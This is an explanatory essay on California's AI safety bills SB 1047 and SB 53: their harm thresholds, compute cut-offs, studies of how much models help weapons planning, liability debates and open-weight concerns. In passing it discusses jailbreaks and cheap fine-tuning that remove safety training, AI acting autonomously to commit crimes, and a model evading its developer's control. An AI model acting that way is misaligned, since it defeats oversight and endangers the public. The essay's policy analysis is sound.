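# California's SB 1047 and SB 53: the dispute over mass-casualty harms from AI

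## What did SB 1047 mean by "critical harm", and what would it have required?

Senate Bill 1047 was a California AI safety bill that would have required companies training the largest models to take reasonable care against "critical harm", meaning roughly mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Nearly every duty in the bill depended on that term. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and both houses approved the final text at the end of August, as CalMatters (2024) reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A year later he signed SB 53, a different law focused on disclosure.

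### Which models the bill covered

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers through a vast amount of arithmetic, and the total number of operations is called the model's training compute. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can observe the model's abilities only afterwards. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using training compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then using tests to help decide which precautions make sense.

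Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to change its behaviour. It can teach a model to draft legal documents, or weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, and their developers cannot recall them.

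The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, applied to a "covered model". Initially, this meant a model whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. The bill defined a large computing cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations a second; at that rate, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its developer, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could have changed the operation counts but not the dollar amounts, which would have changed only with inflation.

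The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis from April, gives Wiener's reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. He argued that average performance rises predictably with compute. The largest models of the day had used about 10^25 operations, and tests of them had found warning signs but no capability for harm on the scale he had in mind, so he thought it prudent to start testing at the next tenfold step. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the number would be obsolete within a year, and that a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis friendly to the bill, partly conceded the point, because its staff did not rule out that better data and design would one day let a 10^25 model cause a critical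 harm.

The critics were right about the 10^26 threshold, though not about the year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Those models would have fallen outside SB 1047's starting definition. The February draft, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), might well have included them, because it also covered any model likely to match a 2024 model that used 10^26 operations on standard benchmarks. The Senate committee complained that nobody could tell which benchmarks counted, and lawmakers later dropped that test.

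The agency might not have been able to close the gap, either. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by January 2027. Once that happened, lowering the operation threshold would not have covered any more models, because they would still have fallen below the $100 million minimum.

The fine-tuning threshold had a different weakness. The original developer was to answer for everything a fine-tuner did using up to nearly a third of the original compute, and the Assembly committee's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee so much. The staff cited leaked figures indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a word or less). According to OpenAI's own guidance, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour at 50 to 100 examples, or some 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth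 of GPT-4's reported training data. The final wording is also awkward, because its list of "covered model derivatives" includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, excludes the cheap ones. thezvi nonetheless took cheap fine-tunes to remain the original developer's responsibility, and that was evidently the intention.

### The four kinds of harm

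Under SB 1047, creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counted as a critical harm if it led to mass casualties. Property damage alone did not count under this clause. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, understandably objected to this in the spring of 2024. A radiological device that closed a port for a year but killed nobody would not fit the clause, no matter how much the closure cost.

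Cyberattacks counted as critical harm if they struck critical infrastructure and caused either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Losses from a series of attacks could be added together. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose loss would debilitate security, the economy, public health or safety in California. The model had to conduct the attack itself or give "precise instructions" for it, but the bill did not define "precise". A working exploit with steps for delivering it to a particular control system would surely have qualified, while a general lecture on how utilities connect their networks would not have. It is less clear whether fragments of help, given over months to an attacker using the model as a coding assistant, would have qualified.

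The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight. The model's conduct had to be such that, if a person did it, it would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or would amount to soliciting or abetting such a crime. By basing the test on a person's conduct, the drafters avoided the question of whether software can intend anything. They also excluded many ordinary accidents, such as a mundane bug in an automated dispatch system that caused huge financial losses. The February draft had a looser conduct requirement, which any violation of the Penal Code would have met.

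The last category covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. It would probably have included the radiological device in the port.

SB 1047 set an exact minimum for financial damage but not for "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths were enough and whether injuries also counted. SB 53 later set a specific number for casualties.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

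The central term in the February draft was "hazardous capability", meaning a model's ability to enable one of the listed harms "in a way that would be significantly more difficult" without such a model. This tested for what specialists call uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could do with other sources, such as a search engine or a textbook. The draft also counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring them out. For cyberattacks and criminal conduct, the draft had only the $500 million test. Lawmakers later added a mass-casualty test for both.

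The Assembly committee's staff found a gap in the uplift test. If a robot went on a stabbing spree, the bill might not have applied, because the robot's maker could have done the same with a knife and the harm was therefore not much harder to cause without the model. Wiener and the sponsors said they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The staff replaced the general uplift test with a narrower exclusion for public information, which they called imperfect, partly because the information online might have come from another advanced AI.

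The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. Amendments in August 2024 added the reference to an ordinary person. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the case the drafters had in mind. If a model did an expert's work of piecing together obscure virology papers, and someone released a bioweapon as a result, the developer could not use the fact that the papers were public as a defense. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the phrase is unclear, because the "ordinary person" of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) seems to know very little, and much that programmers consider basic might not be accessible to that person.

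Two more exclusions dealt with causation. If someone combined a covered model with other software, the harm would not have counted unless the model materially contributed to what that software could do. For example, if a criminal used a chatbot only to translate the menus of existing malware, harm from the malware would not have counted. Harm also would not have counted unless the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. The inclusion of storage would have covered a developer whose poor security let thieves take the model's weights. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would apply a "but-for" test here, asking whether the attacker could have done the damage anyway.

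"Caused" alone would have been enough for a model that carried out an attack itself. But in most of the scenarios people worried about, a person commits the act with means the model supplied, and a defendant can argue that the criminal's free choice was the real cause. Adding "enabled" rules out that argument. "Materially" excludes trivial help; thezvi reads the word as requiring a significant contribution that made a difference to the outcome. This restored some of the uplift test from the February draft, but that draft compared the world with covered models to a world without them, while the final version looked at what the particular developer's model had contributed.

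### What developers would have had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and build the ability to shut it down. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for and prevent critical harm, put senior staff in charge of following it, and publish a redacted copy. The shutdown duty would have covered training and every copy under the developer's control. It would not have covered copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, an exemption thezvi regarded as a legal concession to open models and a real danger in practice.

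Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model, or used it internally for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. This would have barred a company from using such a model to write its own software, even if it never released the model.

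Reasonable care is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. As a legal analysis in Lawfare points out, AI developers already owe it to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. SB 1047 mostly added ways to apply the standard before anything went wrong. A court could have weighed the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of rival companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and an executive at least as senior as the chief technology officer would have signed an annual statement to the state's Attorney General.

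Developers also had to report any "AI safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. This meant an event that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, in one of these ways:

- a covered model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- the weights escaped, or someone stole, leaked, misused or gained unauthorised access to them;
- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
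- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The first three cases did not require anyone to be hurt. The final text also did not require the developer to have been careless, though thezvi read the definition as requiring this.

The Attorney General could have sued over violations and asked for an injunction, damages and, in bad cases, punitive damages. Except for breaches of the whistleblower rules, developers faced civil penalties only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach the scale of a critical harm. Penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one, or $20 million and $60 million for a model whose training compute cost $200 million. In a $500 million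 disaster, damages would have been the larger threat.

### Three cases

Suppose attackers black out part of California's power grid by following precise instructions from a covered model, and do $600 million of damage. The grid is critical infrastructure and the loss is above the bill's minimum, so this is a critical harm if an ordinary person could not have found the instructions elsewhere and the attackers would have failed without them. The developer would not necessarily have broken the law, because its duty was to take reasonable care. It would have had a good defence if it had tested thoroughly, installed sensible safeguards and could not have foreseen the attack, but a poor one if it had skipped the tests.

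If the same attack did $400 million of damage and injured nobody, it would no longer be a critical harm under the cyberattack clause, unless a related attack added another $100 million. A prosecutor might try the catch-all, but a court would probably hesitate to let a general phrase override a specific figure. The developer could still have violated the bill, which prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable *risk* of critical harm. A model that helped with a $400 million attack may well have posed an unreasonable risk of a $500 million one. Penalties would have been available because property damage had occurred. If the attackers had got past the model's safeguards, the developer might also have had an incident to report. The Future of Life Institute had complained that a $500 million threshold would be very hard to assess in testing before release. This case supports that complaint,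 because no laboratory test can distinguish a $400 million attack from a $600 million one.

Suppose a model repeats a weapon recipe that is already in textbooks, and someone uses it to kill many people. If an ordinary reader could have found and followed the recipe in a library, the exclusion for public information applies and there is no critical harm, however many die. The answer changes if the model also corrected the user's mistakes, suggested substitutes for ingredients the user could not buy, or explained steps the textbook left out, because that help was not in the book. It also changes if the model did more than provide information, for instance by ordering the materials itself. The case is harder if the recipe is in a graduate textbook that a chemist could follow but most people could not. The drafters' virology example suggests that the exclusion would not have protected the developer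 there.

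## Who thought these harms plausible in 2024, and who did not?

The argument over SB 1047 conflated three claims: that AI could cause harm on this scale within a few years, that a model would give an attacker meaningfully more help than a search engine or a textbook, and that the model's developer should be held responsible for the result. Someone could accept one claim without the others, for example by expecting an AI-assisted attack on a power grid by 2027 but still thinking that regulating against it was not California's role. Several of the bill's best-known opponents never denied that the harms could happen, but objected to who would be liable or to which government would write the rules.

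### Could such harms happen soon?

Even the campaign for SB 1047 did not believe that the models of 2024 could cause a critical harm. In its question-and-answer page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the campaign described "extreme capabilities that models currently do not possess", which it thought models trained in the next couple of years might have. The case for acting anyway was that a law passed after the first disaster would come too late to prevent it. thezvi added that lawmakers reacting to a catastrophe would probably write a much worse bill.

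Two of the three sponsors warned of catastrophic harms in the statements that Senator Scott Wiener's office released in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, said AI might soon help someone shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action made no forecast and talked about the tech industry's political power and the public's distrust of the industry.

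On 7 August, four professors gave the campaign its most prominent endorsement in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, wrote it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. They granted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but called them probable enough to justify testing and saw a real possibility that some would emerge "within years, rather than decades". They also expected the next generation of models to make the case for the bill clearer within a year.

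Their answer to investors who called the risks science fiction was less convincing. They wrote that if the risks were imaginary, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That holds for damages, which a company never pays if no disaster happens, but audits, test records and lawyers cost money whether or not the risks are real.

In September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", as Axios reported in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Some signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill, so they had little to gain at work by signing.

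Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and the third winner of the same Turing Award, thought these people were wrong about the technology. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, and blamed inexperience, naïveté about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". The charge of inexperience hardly fits Hinton, though it is more plausible for young staff at a company that recruits people who expect fast progress. LeCun was making a forecast that could be checked against later models.

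Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, went further in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), written just after the veto. He endorsed the view that "AI safety" had come to mean speculative risks with little basis in science, and accused the bill's backers of using science-fiction stories about superintelligence. Some supporters did worry about superintelligence, but the bill's definition of critical harm did not depend on it, because a model would not have to be smarter than people in general to write a working attack on a water system.

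Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, made a more careful version of the complaint. They wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that the bill lacked an "evidentiary basis" and put speculative misuse ahead of misuse that was already visible, such as scams and non-consensual pornography. They also cited a paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, which argues that the sudden "emergent" abilities reported in language models are an illusion. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the apparent jumps to the way researchers score the tests, and find that performance improves gradually under smoother scoring. This is a reason to doubt that a dangerous ability will appear without warning, but one could still develop gradually.

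Other prominent opponents did not address how likely the harms were. In her Fortune article, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the listed harms were already crimes. Meta told Wiener that it shared his aim of developing the most capable models safely. OpenAI treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as a matter of national security, which suggests that it did not think them fanciful.

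Many of the people in this dispute had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disclosed that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI firms, including open-source developers. Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Meta and OpenAI were building the kind of models the bill would regulate. On the other side, according to an earlier Fortune report (2024), the Center for AI Safety received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with AI risk, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, advised Elon Musk's company xAI. These ties are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they are not evidence about whether a chatbot can help make a pathogen.

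### How much would a model add?

The employees mentioned "expanded access to biological weapons" in their statement, which is a claim about uplift. Testing it means comparing people who have a model with similar people who do not. Two studies published in January 2024 made this comparison for biology.

RAND, an American policy research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest. They had twelve small teams play attackers planning a biological attack, with three teams on each of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team could use only the internet, while the other two also had a language model. The teams worked for up to seven weeks, for at most 80 hours per person, and specialists then judged whether the plans were viable. The plans made with a model were not significantly better or worse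 than those made without one. The researchers concluded that language models could not usefully help plan such an attack at the time.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 100 people: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The biologists assigned GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered questions about the stages of producing and releasing a biological agent. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered at most a mild uplift.

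A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. With about 25 people on each side of a comparison, a difference usually has to exceed half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so a modest real benefit could easily have gone undetected. RAND's comparison was even smaller, with only four teams working without a model. Neither study found a large benefit, but neither could rule out a small one.

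Both studies also tested models that the bill would not have covered, because no model of the time had reached 10^26 operations. The studies support the claim that the models of 2023 were not yet much help to a would-be bioterrorist, which the bill's campaign had conceded. To conclude that such help was implausible, a sceptic must also assume either that later models would not get much better at these tasks or that a lack of information was never what held attackers back. LeCun argued something like the first. Lofgren and Eshoo came close to the second when they argued that the government should control the physical tools needed to make weapons instead of controlling the models.

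The point about physical tools is serious, because attackers with a good written plan can still fail for lack of materials, equipment or laboratory skill. Neither study could settle it, since nobody in them tried to make anything. If practical skill is the obstacle, a model that only improves written plans adds little to the risk, but one that can diagnose a failed experiment might add a great deal. The studies also don't address cyberattacks, where a model's output can itself be the weapon.

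Anthropic cited other evidence in its August letter to Newsom. It said its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts showed a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps in as little as one to three years (Anthropic, 2024). The letter gave no figures, so outsiders could not check the claim. Such a trend is still compatible with the null results, because it would appear across successive models and each of the two studies covered only one point in time.

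### Should the developer answer for it?

Ng mainly objected to holding developers responsible for what others do with their models. *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone* (2024) compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that motor manufacturers held liable for bombs would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, so lawmakers should regulate applications, where they can assess the danger, rather than the general technology.

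Anthropic (2024) rejected this kind of comparison in a July letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop's manufacturer for an attack planned on the laptop, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But it argued that a model's developer can in principle train the model to refuse, and so has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

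That claim depends heavily on the words "in principle". Ng had already pointed out that users regularly find jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's safety training, and that Anthropic's researchers had published one that was hard to defend against. If safeguards do not hold and the harms are near, the natural conclusion is that a developer should withhold a dangerous model, even though it seems harsh to punish a developer for failing to do what nobody knows how to do. Ng's argument favours unrestricted release only if the harms are also unlikely, so it depends on the forecast that he and the bill's supporters disagreed about.

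Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, objected that no developer can predict every use of a model. That is true, but the bill required reasonable care against a short list of extreme harms. The professors emphasized this limit in their letter, pointing out that developers would assess their own risks and would not be strictly liable (liable regardless of fault) if a catastrophe occurred.

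Andreessen Horowitz's point that the harms were already illegal has some force as an argument against duplicate laws. But those laws punish the attacker, and somebody planning a mass killing has already decided to risk prison. SB 1047 was aimed at the company that supplied the means. The firm had a stronger case against Wiener's assurance that the bill created no new liability for startups, because the bill added duties, audits and penalties to ordinary negligence law. Its evidence that the bill would cover startups was weaker. It cited startups that had raised over $100 million, but the bill's test was the cost of training a single model. It also said that three existing models exceeded the bill's fine-tuning threshold, but it counted the computation used to train them from scratch.

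In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) objected on different grounds. It supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely, but argued that federal agencies with the relevant expertise should handle weapons risks, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That was a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to having state agencies enforce the weapons provisions.

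Anthropic agreed that in theory the federal government might handle these risks best, but it backed a state framework because it feared that Congress would not act in time. So the two companies disagreed less about the danger than about whether Congress would act. OpenAI's position also left open whether developers should be held responsible for critical harms, because a federal law could impose the same duties.

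### Anthropic's proposal and the August amendments

Anthropic's July letter was headed "support if amended". The company thought existing models were mostly incapable of catastrophic harm but saw a "strong likelihood" that models would become capable of it in the near future. It objected to the bill's enforcement provisions. As then drafted, the bill allowed the state to sue for large penalties before any harm had occurred, if a developer's safety protocol fell short of standards that did not yet exist. Anthropic had spent months on its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product, and it feared that a new state agency would guess wrong.

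Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a protocol but letting them decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, developers would face penalties mainly for failing to follow their protocol or lying about it. If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had materially contributed, the developer would share liability. Anthropic expected this to appeal even to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in but could be liable if they were wrong.

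That feature is also the plan's weakness. A penalty after a disaster deters a company only if the company thinks the disaster might happen. A developer whose leaders share LeCun's view would spend little on prevention, even though it would need the incentive most. A very large disaster could also cost more than the developer is worth, and liability above that amount would add no deterrence.

Legislators adopted much of Anthropic's proposal in August. They dropped the new Frontier Model Division, the penalty of perjury for false certifications and the rules on uniform pricing. They limited most civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the more familiar "reasonable care", and made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging that care. But they kept the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents,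 though Anthropic had asked for 15 days. They also kept the catch-all category of critical harm, which Anthropic had wanted removed, and the identity checks on customers buying large amounts of computing power.

Some supporters were dismayed. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus quoted the ethicist Carissa Véliz's summary that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That summary overstated the change, which had mostly removed the power to collect money before any harm occurred. Anthropic complained in its August letter that the Attorney General could still seek injunctions under the whole bill at that stage.

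In that letter, dated 21 August and signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It reasonably expected the burden on companies like itself to be manageable, since it already had a policy of the kind the bill required, which some of its competitors lacked.

### Models anyone can download

The bill's critics worried most about its effect on open-weight models. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, explained in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that developers who publish a model can hardly track how others change it, or ensure that an off switch still works. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy privacy chief, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers".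 Mozilla (2024), in a letter with the open-model organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, asked lawmakers to match each party's responsibility to its ability to cause or prevent harm. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that if liability led Meta to stop publishing weights, startups that could not afford to train their own models would suffer most.

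Li predicted that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source work, because programmers would not build on something that might be deleted. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), an article that Wiener's office helped to place, Bengio replied that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. The critics had a point about the drafting, though. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured the open-source community that the duty covered only models that developers controlled, but the definition in the same document applied that limit only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself. Andreessen Horowitz noticed the gap, and the final text applied the limit to the covered model too.

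The other response was the $10 million rule, which made fine-tuners responsible for large enough fine-tunes. Wiener presented both changes as responses to the open-source community's concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank.

These replies are weaker than they seem. Removing a model's safety training can cost a tiny fraction of the $10 million threshold, so the original developer would have stayed responsible for the modification that worried people most, against which Ng knew of no defence. Because the threshold counted each developer's spending separately, three companies in succession could each have spent $4 million adapting a model without any of them taking over responsibility, even though the last version might have had little in common with the first. Above the threshold, responsibility could have passed to a foreign group that no Californian court could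 reach. Limiting the shutdown duty made compliance possible but did not make anyone safer.

The final text also did not say what reasonable care means for a release that cannot be undone. A developer could strip out the safeguards itself, test what remained, and publish the weights only if the result was harmless enough. If the stripped model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not lawfully have published it. The bill did not explicitly ban open release, but it could have had that effect for sufficiently capable models. Bengio accepted this, pointing to an open model that people were already using to generate child sexual abuse images and that nobody could withdraw. He wanted a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, to decide how much risk was worth the benefits of openness. Under SB 1047, the developer would have decided first, and then a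 court if the Attorney General sued.

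## Why did Newsom veto SB 1047, and how does SB 53 define catastrophic risk?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Senator Wiener that California should act before a disaster, but objected to how the bill identified dangerous models. He thought the cost and number of operations needed to train a model were poor measures of danger. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of how AI systems and their abilities are developing.

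The point about small models is sound, but it supports covering more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered. The argument about deployment works better for some harms than for others. An unreliable model does more damage in a hospital than in a video game, so it makes sense to regulate its use in hospitals. But someone planning a cyberattack chooses where to use the model, regardless of whether the law classes that setting as high-risk. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi argued that the state cannot make users, let alone the systems themselves, obey limits on use, so it has to regulate development.

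Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that the harms could happen. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. Unlike OpenAI, he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act.

Newsom was vague about how much evidence he needed. He praised federal work on "demonstrable risks to public safety", but testing what models can do is the main way to demonstrate a catastrophic risk before a catastrophe, and SB 1047 would have required those tests.

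Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. In a post quoted by Legal Dive, he said companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Two of the bill's three sponsors replied that catastrophic harms might come soon.

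In a commentary from LawAI, a legal think tank, a self-described sceptic of AI regulation in general complains that some writers accept that AI could kill thousands of people and that targeted rules are needed, yet oppose every actual bill. This criticism only partly applies to Newsom, who signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047.

### What the governor's experts found

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had argued against SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the group's final report, came out on 17 June 2025 and took no position on any bill.

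They sorted the risks by strength of evidence, following an international review led by Yoshua Bengio. Scams, non-consensual intimate images, bias and privacy violations were already causing clear harm. For AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, the evidence was "unclear but growing", and experts' forecasts ranged from a few months to decades.

That could be taken to support Lofgren and Eshoo's complaint about speculative misuse, but Bommasani and colleagues argued that lawmakers can also rely on simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. The analogy makes the case for AI risk look a little stronger than it is, because physicists can calculate the yield of a bomb, while no comparable theory predicts what a model will enable a novice to do.

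The group also had evidence that Newsom lacked when he vetoed the bill:

- In February 2025, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the safeguards it reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
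- In April, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.
- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks.
- OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test.

Most of this evidence came from the developers, and none of it showed a novice making a weapon. But three competing companies had reported movement in the same direction within a few months. On this evidence, the four professors who endorsed SB 1047 were right about what the next generation of models would show.

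The group summed up its advice as "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state should draw on their expertise and have them publish their safety practices and risk assessments. But tobacco and oil companies had hidden or disputed their own research findings, so outsiders need ways to check what developers report. The group recommended independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It also told lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger beyond what people already accept from tools such as search engines. This is close to the uplift test in SB 1047's first draft.

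### The two definitions compared

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above a set size, in a single incident where the model does one of several listed things. The definition requires both harm of that size and one of the listed behaviors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as alternatives, which would make the term much broader than it is.

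| | Critical harm (SB 1047) | Catastrophic risk (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage, except under the weapons clause | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, not counting lost equity value |
| Single incident | Not required for cyberattacks: losses from related attacks could be added together | Required |
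| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure that the model conducts or gives precise instructions for | Attacks on any target, if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Autonomous crime | Limited human oversight, and conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or abetting one | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft |
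| Evading control | Not listed | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Catch-all | Other grave harms of comparable severity | None |
| Exclusions | Information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere; harm involving other software, unless the model materially contributed; harm the developer did not cause or materially enable | Information publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model; harm involving other software, unless the model materially contributed; lawful federal activity |

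SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in some places. Its weapons clause covers property damage, so a radiological device that contaminated a port could count even if it killed nobody, provided the damage exceeded $1 billion. Lost trade might not count towards that figure, because the statute refers to damage to or loss of property. The cyberattack clause does not require the target to be critical infrastructure, as SB 1047's did.

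SB 53's exclusion for public information no longer refers to an ordinary person. It depends only on whether the information is publicly accessible in a similar form, so a weapon recipe in a graduate textbook is excluded even if few readers could follow it. A method that a model pieced together from scattered virology papers would probably still be covered, because no public source sets it out that way.

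The biggest gap concerns cyberattacks. In the earlier example, attackers black out part of the power grid by following a model's precise instructions. If they caused $600 million of damage, the attack would have been a critical harm under SB 1047. SB 53's definition would exclude it, even with $5 billion of damage and a hundred deaths, because people directed the attack. The statute covers expert-level assistance only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

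It is less clear whether the definition covers an attack in which a criminal chooses a target, starts an AI agent and checks on it the next day. The statute does not specify how much supervision is "meaningful", or whether an attacker's supervision counts at all. A prosecutor could argue that only supervision by people trying to restrain the model counts. But on the more natural reading, an attacker who approves every stage of the operation is supervising it, so the attack falls outside the definition.

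The clause on evading control probably does not close the gap. A jailbreak gets a model past its developer's restrictions, but a model that then helps a criminal is still doing what its user wants. The clause seems aimed at a model that escapes control by its own actions.

### How the drafts changed in 2025

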